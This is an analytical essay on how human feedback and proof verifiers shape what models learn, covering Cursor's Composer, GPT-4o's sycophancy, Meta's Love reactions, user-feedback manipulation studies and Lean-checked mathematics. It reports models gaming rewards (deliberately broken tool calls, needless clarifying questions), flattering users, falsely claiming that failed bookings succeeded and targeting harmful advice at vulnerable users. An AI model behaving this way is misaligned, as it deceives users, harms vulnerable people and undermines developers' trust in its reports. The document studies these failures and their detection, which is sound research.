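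In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs its standard tests to check that nothing has become markedly worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a randomized comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These changes are modest, and Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and needs large batches before any progress shows. The noise is unsurprising, since even maintainers' careful reviews were noisy in METR's study.

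The model, Composer, found two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to issue broken tool calls on purpose. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task that the model fails four times in five earns it −0.6 on average when its calls are valid, while a discarded example brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

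The second trick, which was harder to see, was to put off a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. This worked because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking another question never lowered the model's reward overall. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

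In both cases the model had found an action with a reward of zero. Tab's designers deliberately set the reward for making no suggestion to zero, so that the model would hold back poor ones. Composer's reward accidentally created a similar option on tasks the user had asked it to do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. On a benchmark, a model that cheats scores higher. Real users are trying to get something done and react badly when it fails, so each trick in effect becomes a "bug report" on the training system. This is fair for failures that users notice. But by Cursor's own account, the reward built from users' reactions encouraged the clarifying questions, so it took the company's monitoring to catch them. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, so it is weak against tricks that users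 enjoy.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made flattery worse in some cases.

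OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the evaluations that governed release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The company judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training. The trial was therefore a weak check for sycophancy, because a model that had learned in training to earn thumbs-ups by flattery would earn them in the trial too.

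By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

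OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't isolate the effect of the ratings. In a cleaner comparison at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to Love reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the team trained a separate model on a million examples to predict the chance of one, and used its prediction as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. This predictor is a human model that the team built openly, unlike the one that probably formed inside Tab. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts that real users gave.

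In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on Love reactions raised their rate by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The answers became noticeably bubblier. Helpfulness scores fell, more so at the larger weight, and safety scores fell as well. The predictor tended to give low scores to proper refusals, which people seldom love. When the training was pushed too far, the model kept ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a Love reaction to close a conversation warmly, and the model had learned to write the closing itself. Because only the weight on approval changed, the experiment is better evidence than the GPT‑4o episode that training on approval can make a model less useful.

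### Different answers for people who can be manipulated

Flattery is at least easy to notice when every user gets it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well at first. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the team trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using a method designed for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

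In the four settings, simulated users discussed personal problems such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions. When all the users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because they could not see the error and gave a good rating.

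The team then split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the paper calls gameable, rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Short background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and give everyone else sound advice. The result held even without notes that explicitly described a user as gullible.

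A small minority of gameable users is enough for training to favour giving them harmful answers, because the model can answer each group differently. Suppose 70% of ordinary users and 50% of gameable users approve of a good answer, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users approve of a harmful one. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone good answers gets approval 69.6% of the time, giving everyone harmful answers gets it 11.6% of the time, and giving each group the kind it approves of more often gets it 70.4% of the time. Training favours this last policy as soon as the model can tell the groups apart. Overall approval rises by less than one percentage point, which a company would take for ordinary progress.

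The usual remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, but this had little effect on the behaviour. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, instead of lying about failed bookings, the model began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not stop the harmful advice.

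These results came from simulated users, and the team concedes that one of its settings, in which harmful choices led to pleasant experiences and so to higher ratings, was unrealistic. But the result requires only that a few real people reward bad advice, which is plausible. Paid raters offer some protection because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

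In a later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings, made half the users gameable, and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than those to other users. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but to grow with it in the settings about first-time harmful behaviour (0.81) and politics (0.72).

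To find out why, they changed the setting about first-time behaviour step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The correlations came close to those in therapy only when they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting a wish for validation in someone's writing and exploiting it. A generator that already understands people well therefore gives a human filter more behaviour to select from, both helpful and harmful.

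Safety training accounted for the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues also suggest that the training method matters. Their method compared five answers to the same prompt, so it could reinforce only what the model already tended to say. Williams and colleagues' method picked the best and worst of 160 conversations, so a single rare harmful answer could enter the training data. Neither study used real users, and the largest model in the second is far smaller than the models companies now deploy.

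### When exposure changes what people prefer

Each of these loops treats people's preferences as given. If people come to like what they see often, their verdicts partly reflect the model's own earlier output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* describes people's tastes by a list of numbers w, one for each feature of an output, and updates it after every round:

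new w = (1 − β) · old w + β · (average features of the model's new outputs)

Tastes shift faster when β is larger. People pick according to their current tastes, and retraining follows the same e^r rule as with fixed ratings.

Suppose people who start with no preference use the generator whose correct proofs are 75% long and 25% short. They see mostly long proofs, so their tastes drift towards long ones. They then pick more long proofs, and the process continues until short proofs disappear. By then people do want long proofs, and anyone reading the record of their choices would conclude so, but the preference came from the generator. The paper proves that when a model trains only on picked outputs, the loop can settle on any single output if that output is distinct in its features and starts with a large enough lead in both the model and people's tastes.

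In the paper's main experiment, users initially preferred airplanes, which appeared in about 10% of the image generator's first outputs. After 20 rounds, airplanes appeared in more than 95%. When users initially preferred cats, the generator moved towards cats. These results confirm the lock-in but are weak evidence that exposure contributed to it. With β set at 0.01, exposure could have replaced at most 18% of users' original taste in 20 rounds, and users with a fixed preference for airplanes would have moved the generator in the same direction.

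Adding enough fresh data from outside the loop in every round leaves only one possible end point, whatever people preferred at the start. The proof requires so much outside data that picked outputs can make up only about 0.3% of the training set, even if people favour their best-liked output over their least-liked by no more than about seven to one. In practice, less was enough, and the classes stayed nearly even when picked images made up 10%. The outside data then largely determines the result, so whoever chooses it takes over much of the filter's role.

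### When some of the voters are hostile

Some people may vote against what they or others want, for example to damage a competitor's product. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* extends the theory to a mixture of honest and hostile users. The average satisfaction of honest users is still guaranteed to rise if the hostile users' ratings are positively correlated with theirs, but not if the correlation is negative.

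In the earlier example, users pick from many candidates and prefer short proofs two to one. If a fifth of the users are hostile and favour long proofs ten to one, the share of short proofs settles at about 69% instead of approaching 100%. The formula would give the same share if that fifth sincerely preferred long proofs just as strongly. When it discusses defences, the paper warns that a program that removes unusual votes may also remove a minority's real preferences.

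Reversing carefully chosen preference labels does far more damage than reversing random ones. In one experiment, researchers retrained an image generator on images picked by users who liked airplanes most and trucks least. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of the preference labels, the generator still made a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, but when an attack algorithm selected which 20% to reverse, it made mostly the images that users liked least. Adding real photographs moved the output away from the attackers' goal and towards the mix of subjects in the photographs, but no closer to what the users preferred.

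Language models have the same weakness. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that one ordinary user's prompts and votes can change what a model tells everyone, including on matters of fact, while barely changing its general test scores.

### Signs that acceptance has parted from purpose

One warning sign is that people accept more outputs but keep less of what they accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. If each line of a five-line suggestion independently has an 80% chance of being right, suggesting only the first line will satisfy the programmer 80% of the time, while suggesting all five will do so only 33% of the time.

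Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 Python problems by using a predictor of acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show. Once the first lines of the solution were in place, the predictor gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 problems. On at least 40 of those, the fragment was a single token. The predictor had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, so part of the bias toward short fragments could come from the training data.

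GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then leave in their code. That measure is harder to satisfy with fragments, but it can encourage padding. Early versions of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly and filled them with comments, until the company added a penalty. A builder therefore needs several measures, including at least one that training does not reward.

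A later measure helps less if it is only another form of approval. At Meta, users whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If warmth also brings people back, a company that switches from measuring Love reactions to measuring retention may keep rewarding warmth. Code offers better evidence because a programmer can find out a month later whether an edit caused a bug.

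Another sign is a fall in the share of requests that produce a result people can judge. Composer edited less often while its reward looked healthy. Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, which could mean better judgement or too much caution. Cursor could find out which by showing programmers a small random sample of the suggestions Tab would have hidden and counting how many they accept.

Average scores can hide behaviour that a model directs only at certain users. Williams and colleagues tested for this by giving their trained model pairs of conversations that differed almost only in how they described the user, and comparing the answers. A builder can run the same test on real prompts, changing only the signs that a user is lonely, credulous or eager for agreement. The prompts should come from the loop's own training data, because general benchmarks missed the behaviour. The model's written reasoning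 is a poor way to detect it, because in the same study that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

Comparing regular users with newcomers can help show whether people's tastes have shifted. If regular users prefer the latest version and newcomers prefer an older one, the regulars may have grown used to the model's habits, or they may have learned to use it better. Asking both groups for their reasons would help tell these explanations apart, but a loop that trains only on clicks doesn't collect those reasons.

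## Human choices that remain when a verifier does the filtering

A builder who doesn't want a model to learn from people's reactions can leave the filtering to the proof checker Lean. People still decide which theorems the loop works on, how to state them, which correct proofs to prefer and which results to use afterwards. The builder can reduce human influence on each of these choices, but usually has to give something up to do so.

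### Where the problems come from

Most loops use problems that people collected, and each collection reflects what its makers thought worth solving. The research group Epoch AI tests models on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main website on Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought looked hardest and were most interesting, and required that a solution be worth a paper in a high-level journal. If he was choosing from a list of 600, his selection could convey up to about 300 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to pick 68 from 600. Epoch AI uses the problems only for testing, but in a training loop they would give the model some information about mathematicians' taste before Lean checked any proofs.

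The alternative is a system that invents its own problems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in this direction with Minimo, a system that starts from a language model with random parameters and no training on human text. The team supplies only the axioms of a domain, written in a formal logic of the same family as Lean's. As the model writes a conjecture, a program restricts it to continuations that can still lead to a well-formed statement, so even the untrained model's conjectures are well-formed. The same model then guides the search for proofs. Training favours conjectures that are hard for the current prover but still provable, and these get harder as the prover improves. In all three domains tested (propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory), Minimo got better both at posing hard, true conjectures and at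 proving them.

Minimo's starting generator contributes no information about human purposes, so I(G; H) = 0 in the notation used earlier. The problems Minimo invents, like any model's outputs, have no separate term. Apart from the design of the system, such information can enter only through the axioms, which reveal little beyond the fact that people study arithmetic and groups.

The drawback is that nothing steers Minimo towards theorems anyone cares about. If a tangled identity about sums of zeros is as hard for it as a theorem about primes, the training rule rewards both equally. The three domains are also far from olympiad problems.

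Dong and Ma's STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), from 2025, keeps more human input and is meant to produce stronger provers. It starts from pretrained language models. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes its conjecturer, which learns to propose theorems that the current prover can barely prove. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the prover works on these conjectures and the original training theorems, using expert iteration. STP therefore still gets information about people from the pretraining text and the theorems people supplied.

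*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics, even when the prompts are diverse. Filtering by difficulty may explain this. Suppose half the conjectures concern inequalities and half number theory, and 30% of the inequalities but only 20% of the number theory conjectures are of the right difficulty. If the conjecturer retrains only on conjectures of the right difficulty, the ratio of inequalities to number theory grows by half each round, and after ten rounds inequalities make up 98%. A real prover would get better at inequalities, which might slow or reverse the process. Adding human-written theorems in every round would keep the topics broader, but it would also bring back the choices of the people who wrote them.

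"Zero Data" in the full title of *Absolute Zero* (2025) means that nobody has to collect training problems. The training algorithm starts from a pretrained language model, which invents small programming tasks and then solves them. For a program that doubles a number, the model might have to find the output from the program and the input 3, find an input from the program and the output 6, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Before using a task, the system runs the code to confirm that it is valid and safe and gives the same result every time. The model also generates the first examples, but it still has everything it absorbed from human text in pretraining.

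Inventing problems therefore does little to help a builder make a system that knows little about people, unless the starting generator already knows little about them.

Mathematicians also influence the choice of problems indirectly, by writing the definitions needed to state a problem in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean community's chat, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It states that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At the time, Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Builders can write missing definitions themselves or have an AI system write them, but then someone should check that they are right.

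### A proof of the easier question

Nguyễn opened that discussion on 30 November 2025 to report that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős problem 124 in Lean on its own. The problem has two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

In both versions, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 4 + 7 + 9. The bases are whole numbers of at least 3, and the values of 1/(d − 1) for all the bases d must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

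In the easier version, the powers start at d⁰ = 1, so every base supplies a 1, while in the harder version they start at dᵏ for some k of at least 1, so there are no 1s. The harder version also requires that the bases share no factor greater than 1, because if all the bases were even, for example, every sum would be even too.

A few lines of algebra settle the easier version. Let x be any of the available powers greater than 1. For each base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d then add up to

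1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases shows that the powers below x total at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. Each power therefore exceeds the total of the smaller ones by at most 1. If sums of the smaller powers cover every number up to their total, adding x extends that range without a gap. Repeating this step, starting from the 1s, gives every positive whole number. The argument fails in the harder version because with the bases 3, 4 and 7 no sum equals 1 or 2, and gaps among the small numbers can cause gaps among larger ones.

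Within an hour of Nguyễn's message, Buzzard wrote that somebody who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was right. By midday, Bloom had compared the sources and found two versions of the problem. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper, and Erdős alone had asked the easier one in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought the easier version was at the level of competition problems and doubted that anyone had seriously considered it before.

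The Lean proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in print. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it in 1997, but he called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. So even a specialist with all the papers to hand could not be sure what Erdős meant. Lean would have accepted the proof whichever version he meant, so its acceptance doesn't help settle the question.

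### The cost of checking statements

Some misstatements can be caught because they can't be proved. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no prover can prove it, and that failure may lead somebody to recheck the statement. In Aristotle's case, the easier version is true, so it could be proved despite the misstatement.

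The work needed to check a statement depends mostly on its definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. By contrast, the statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. A month after the OpenAI release, Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

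Xena calls the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, but this is evidence against only some kinds of error. If the definitions left out one of the sporadic groups, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. If they included a group that doesn't belong, the theorem would be weaker than intended but still provable.

Some users write the final statement themselves. FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes an account of Erdős problem 367 in which Boris Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits. The whole process took two to three hours. People can spend that long on a result they intend to use, but not on every statement in a training set. Even at five minutes a statement, checking AlphaProof's 80 million statements would take one person more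 than 3,000 working years.

AlphaProof showed that a loop can train on statements nobody has checked, so people can sensibly check only the theorems they want to rely on. Some computing is wasted on theorems nobody wanted, but people's corrections stay out of the training data. This suits a builder who wants the model to learn little about people.

### Keeping the shortest correct proof

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, built a loop around a tie-break rule that favours short proofs, because training provers on correctness alone makes their proofs convoluted. One prover's solution to the first problem of the 2025 IMO took 4,357 lines of Lean and 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary language.

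The loop starts with 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model writes four simplified versions of every proof, Lean checks them, and the team keeps the shortest correct one (or the original, if none is shorter). The model trains on a simplification only if it is at least 20% shorter than the proof it started from. A proof cut from 100 tokens to 85 therefore becomes a starting point for the next round but not a training example. Gu and colleagues set this threshold so the model would learn substantial simplifications. In later rounds they also paired simplified proofs with the much longer originals.

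They then let the trained model shorten its own results repeatedly. Average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on a set of miniF2F competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on a set of Putnam problems. They also trained a version with reinforcement learning, using the fraction cut as the reward. On the miniF2F proofs, a single attempt by this version cut length by 63.6% on average, compared with 49.0% for expert iteration. But with 32 attempts it did slightly worse than expert iteration, cutting 70.9% compared with 72.3%, because its attempts had become more alike.

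A rule like this can change a model's style much faster than people's preferences do. In the earlier example, a quarter of the correct proofs were short, and people who preferred short ones two to one needed about ten rounds to make nearly all of them short. Suppose the loop instead draws four correct proofs of each theorem and keeps the shortest. At least one of the four is short 68% of the time, so the share of short proofs rises to 68% after one round and 99% after two. Yet we learn nothing about people from which proofs the rule keeps, because anyone with the proofs can count the tokens.

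Gu and colleagues want shorter proofs because people find long ones hard to understand, models may learn less from them, and Lean takes longer to check them. Their experiments support the last two reasons. A model trained on shortened proofs did 2% better on miniF2F, and 28% of shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast. The experiments did not measure whether people understood the shorter proofs better.

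Readers would very likely prefer the shortened versions of the longest proofs. The system first deletes steps that do nothing, which no reader will miss, and it cut one Putnam proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. When proofs are already short, brevity and clarity can conflict. Given two correct proofs that there is always a larger prime, the rule of preferring the shorter one keeps a line that cites the library and discards Euclid's argument, which a teacher would want. Gu and colleagues also complain that provers use powerful automation where a simple step would do, but their rule favours the automation whenever it takes fewer tokens. Comments don't count towards length, so the rule doesn't reward the model for keeping a helpful explanation.

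The method works with any measure that a program can compute, so a builder could also penalize heavy automation or reward useful intermediate results. To find out what suits readers, the builder could show them proofs chosen by four candidate rules and adopt the rule they like best. That choice would put at most two bits of information about their preferences into the loop, however many proofs the rule then chose. But a fixed rule applies to every theorem alike, so it would sometimes give the teacher the proof that suits the programmer. To avoid that, people would have to keep choosing during training, and the model would then learn more about them.

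### What people do with proofs that already check

Mathematicians decline to use many proofs that Lean accepts. A contribution to Mathlib must pass Lean before it can be merged, but the library's reviewers may still request changes or reject it. They consider whether a definition captures the right concept, whether a theorem is general enough to be useful elsewhere, and whether it fits the rest of the library. Since Lean has already checked the proofs, much of the information that reviewers' decisions add is about human purposes.

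*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people threw away valid code. A team was writing a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026, before they had finished, the company Math, Inc. produced a proof with AI. The team kept working on its own version and found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth. They discarded it and wrote the proof properly, still with a lot of help from AI.

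Avigad and colleagues explain that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the formal proof was valuable only for what it offered beyond correctness. Mathematicians want to use such proofs to find generalizations and connections, or to improve their concepts. In contrast, the written proof in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem was mostly incomprehensible, and the Lean version left little doubt that the result was right. Formally checking a proof therefore comes closer to giving people what they want when the theorem was in doubt, though even then Avigad and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in a bare formal proof.

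A model can learn from what people select after a verifier has checked the outputs only if those selections are used in training. Selections made for Mathlib are used this way, as in AlphaProof's main loop. As AI systems contribute more to Mathlib, a later model could train on machine-written proofs that human reviewers had approved.

A builder can limit this by using a fixed version of Mathlib, but will then lack newer definitions. They can go further by taking only definitions and theorem statements from the library and having the prover find its own proofs. This keeps out the reviewers' taste in proofs, though not in theorems. It would also take more computing and probably leave some theorems unproved.

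### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of machine-written proofs on 6 October 2026 still involved many human choices. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. They estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

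People had posed the 4,000 problems and thought them worth solving, so they influenced the collection before the model began. OpenAI then decided what to publish. By Xena's count, only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, so passing Lean's check can't have been a condition for publication. A page on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." By 10 October the company had withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics.

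Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were complete.

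A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct spaces that have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one of these spaces, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, but Lean did not check that claim.

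Readers then made their own choices. The page on Fortnow's site lists 103 of the 372 groups of results, chosen for their relevance to theoretical computer science and nearby fields. Over time, mathematicians will show which results they value by citing some, simplifying others and ignoring the rest. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had taken advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, and promised that future releases would have better citations and exposition, which Lean does not check.

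Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of these later choices will feed back into the model's training. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that the company had disclosed nothing about the model's design or training, or even whether it used Lean while working on the problems. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. Mathematicians' praise would act as a human filter if OpenAI trained on the papers they praised, but not if it trained only on proofs that Lean accepted. Even then, later models could absorb mathematicians' opinions from ordinary web text, because the papers, corrections and commentary are all public.

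### Whether solving the problem was the point

A month before the release, 25 Fields Medal winners criticized AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog, argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. The medallists fear that AI will produce true-or-false results faster than anyone can learn from them, and that ideas will be wasted if no mathematician develops them.

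Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed. The blog Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, so computer-verified proofs made by machines give them more tools. In the other, the researcher M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters most, but pointed out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish. He found it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what these institutions had asked people to do.

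In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the idea that mathematics has one primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want understanding and see problems as a way to reach it. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this range, and he did not want to suggest that many of them, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

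Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to care about understanding. He expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers, they would find new uses for them, some outside mathematics. But he has little sympathy for the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." He imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, whose unrequested identities became famous.

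Lean can't settle this disagreement, and a builder who asks mathematicians to choose among correct proofs has to decide which mathematicians to ask. Suppose a fifth of them always choose Euclid's argument about primes, while the rest have no preference and choose at random. If a quarter of the model's proofs follow Euclid at first and the model is retrained each round on the chosen proofs, 40% will follow Euclid after one round and 92% after ten. Random choices only reproduce the current mix, so the fifth who always choose Euclid determine the long-run result.

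## Testing a trained model for what it has learned about people

A builder who uses Lean as the filter and limits other human choices can still be wrong about what the model has learned about people. Examining only the finished model won't show what it learned in the loop, because most of its knowledge of people probably predates the loop. The builder has to compare it with copies that went through the same training with a different filter.

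### One pool of proofs, three filters

The audit starts from one saved model, which writes, say, eight proofs of each of 5,000 theorems. To keep the comparison fair, the builder uses only theorems with at least one correct proof, and makes three training sets with one proof per theorem. For the verifier's set, the builder picks at random from the proofs that Lean accepts. For the human set, people who can't see Lean's results choose the proof they would accept. For the random set, the builder picks any of the eight at random. Copies of the saved model then train on each set with identical settings. At ten minutes a theorem, the human choices take up to about 830 hours, which is probably the main expense.

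People sometimes accept wrong proofs, so a difference between the human and verifier copies could come from people's mistakes as well as their preferences. To rule out these mistakes, people choose the proofs in a fourth set only from those Lean has accepted. This set and the verifier's set both contain correct proofs of the same theorems, so they differ only in what people preferred.

The builder should train several copies on each set, because chance alone can produce large differences between runs. Using one shared pool also limits the audit to a single round. In later rounds each copy would write its own proofs, which would make it hard to separate the filter's effect from the generator's drift. A longer run is worth doing afterwards, because small preferences compound over rounds.

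### Three measurements

The builder can first test whether training moved the model towards what people favour. This requires pairs of correct proofs of new theorems, with one proof in each pair that people prefer, such as Euclid's argument over a line that cites the library. If y₁ is the favoured proof, y₂ the other, π the trained model and π₀ the saved one, the shift is

D = log [π(y₁ | s) / π(y₂ | s)] − log [π₀(y₁ | s) / π₀(y₂ | s)]

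Subtracting the saved model's preference matters because longer proofs nearly always have lower probability. In the idealized loop, an exact verifier multiplies the probabilities of both proofs by the same factor, so D is zero. If people prefer y₁ two to one and choose from many candidates, D rises by log 2, or about 0.69, per round.

Real training also exaggerates a model's existing habits, which can look like a preference learned from people. To avoid confusing the two, the saved model should already lean towards the favoured proof in half the pairs and away from it in the other half. If it gives odds of 3 to 1 in one half and 1 to 3 in the other, and training squares the odds, then D is log 3 in the first half and −log 3 in the second, and the average is zero.

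The second measurement is for detecting a model of people inside the network. The builder runs each copy on correct proofs that people have accepted or rejected, records its internal activity, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict people's verdicts from that activity. Cursor presumes that its Tab model has a representation of this kind.

A successful probe is hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues describe a long debate over whether a probe reveals what the model has learned or merely picks up the task from the probe's training labels. Comparing copies of the model helps because every copy gets the same probe and labels. The builder should also subtract what a classifier can predict using obvious features such as length.

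Even then, a verifier loop could raise the score without adding any information about people, because training can make information the model already has easier for a simple probe to extract.

Mao and colleagues also show that a model's current performance can be a poor guide to how much it will gain from training. Two checkpoints of the same model both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. An auditor could likewise train each copy briefly on a few hundred human verdicts and measure how quickly it learns to predict new ones. If the copies trained on outputs that people accepted learn no faster than the rest, they probably learned little of general use about people from that earlier training.

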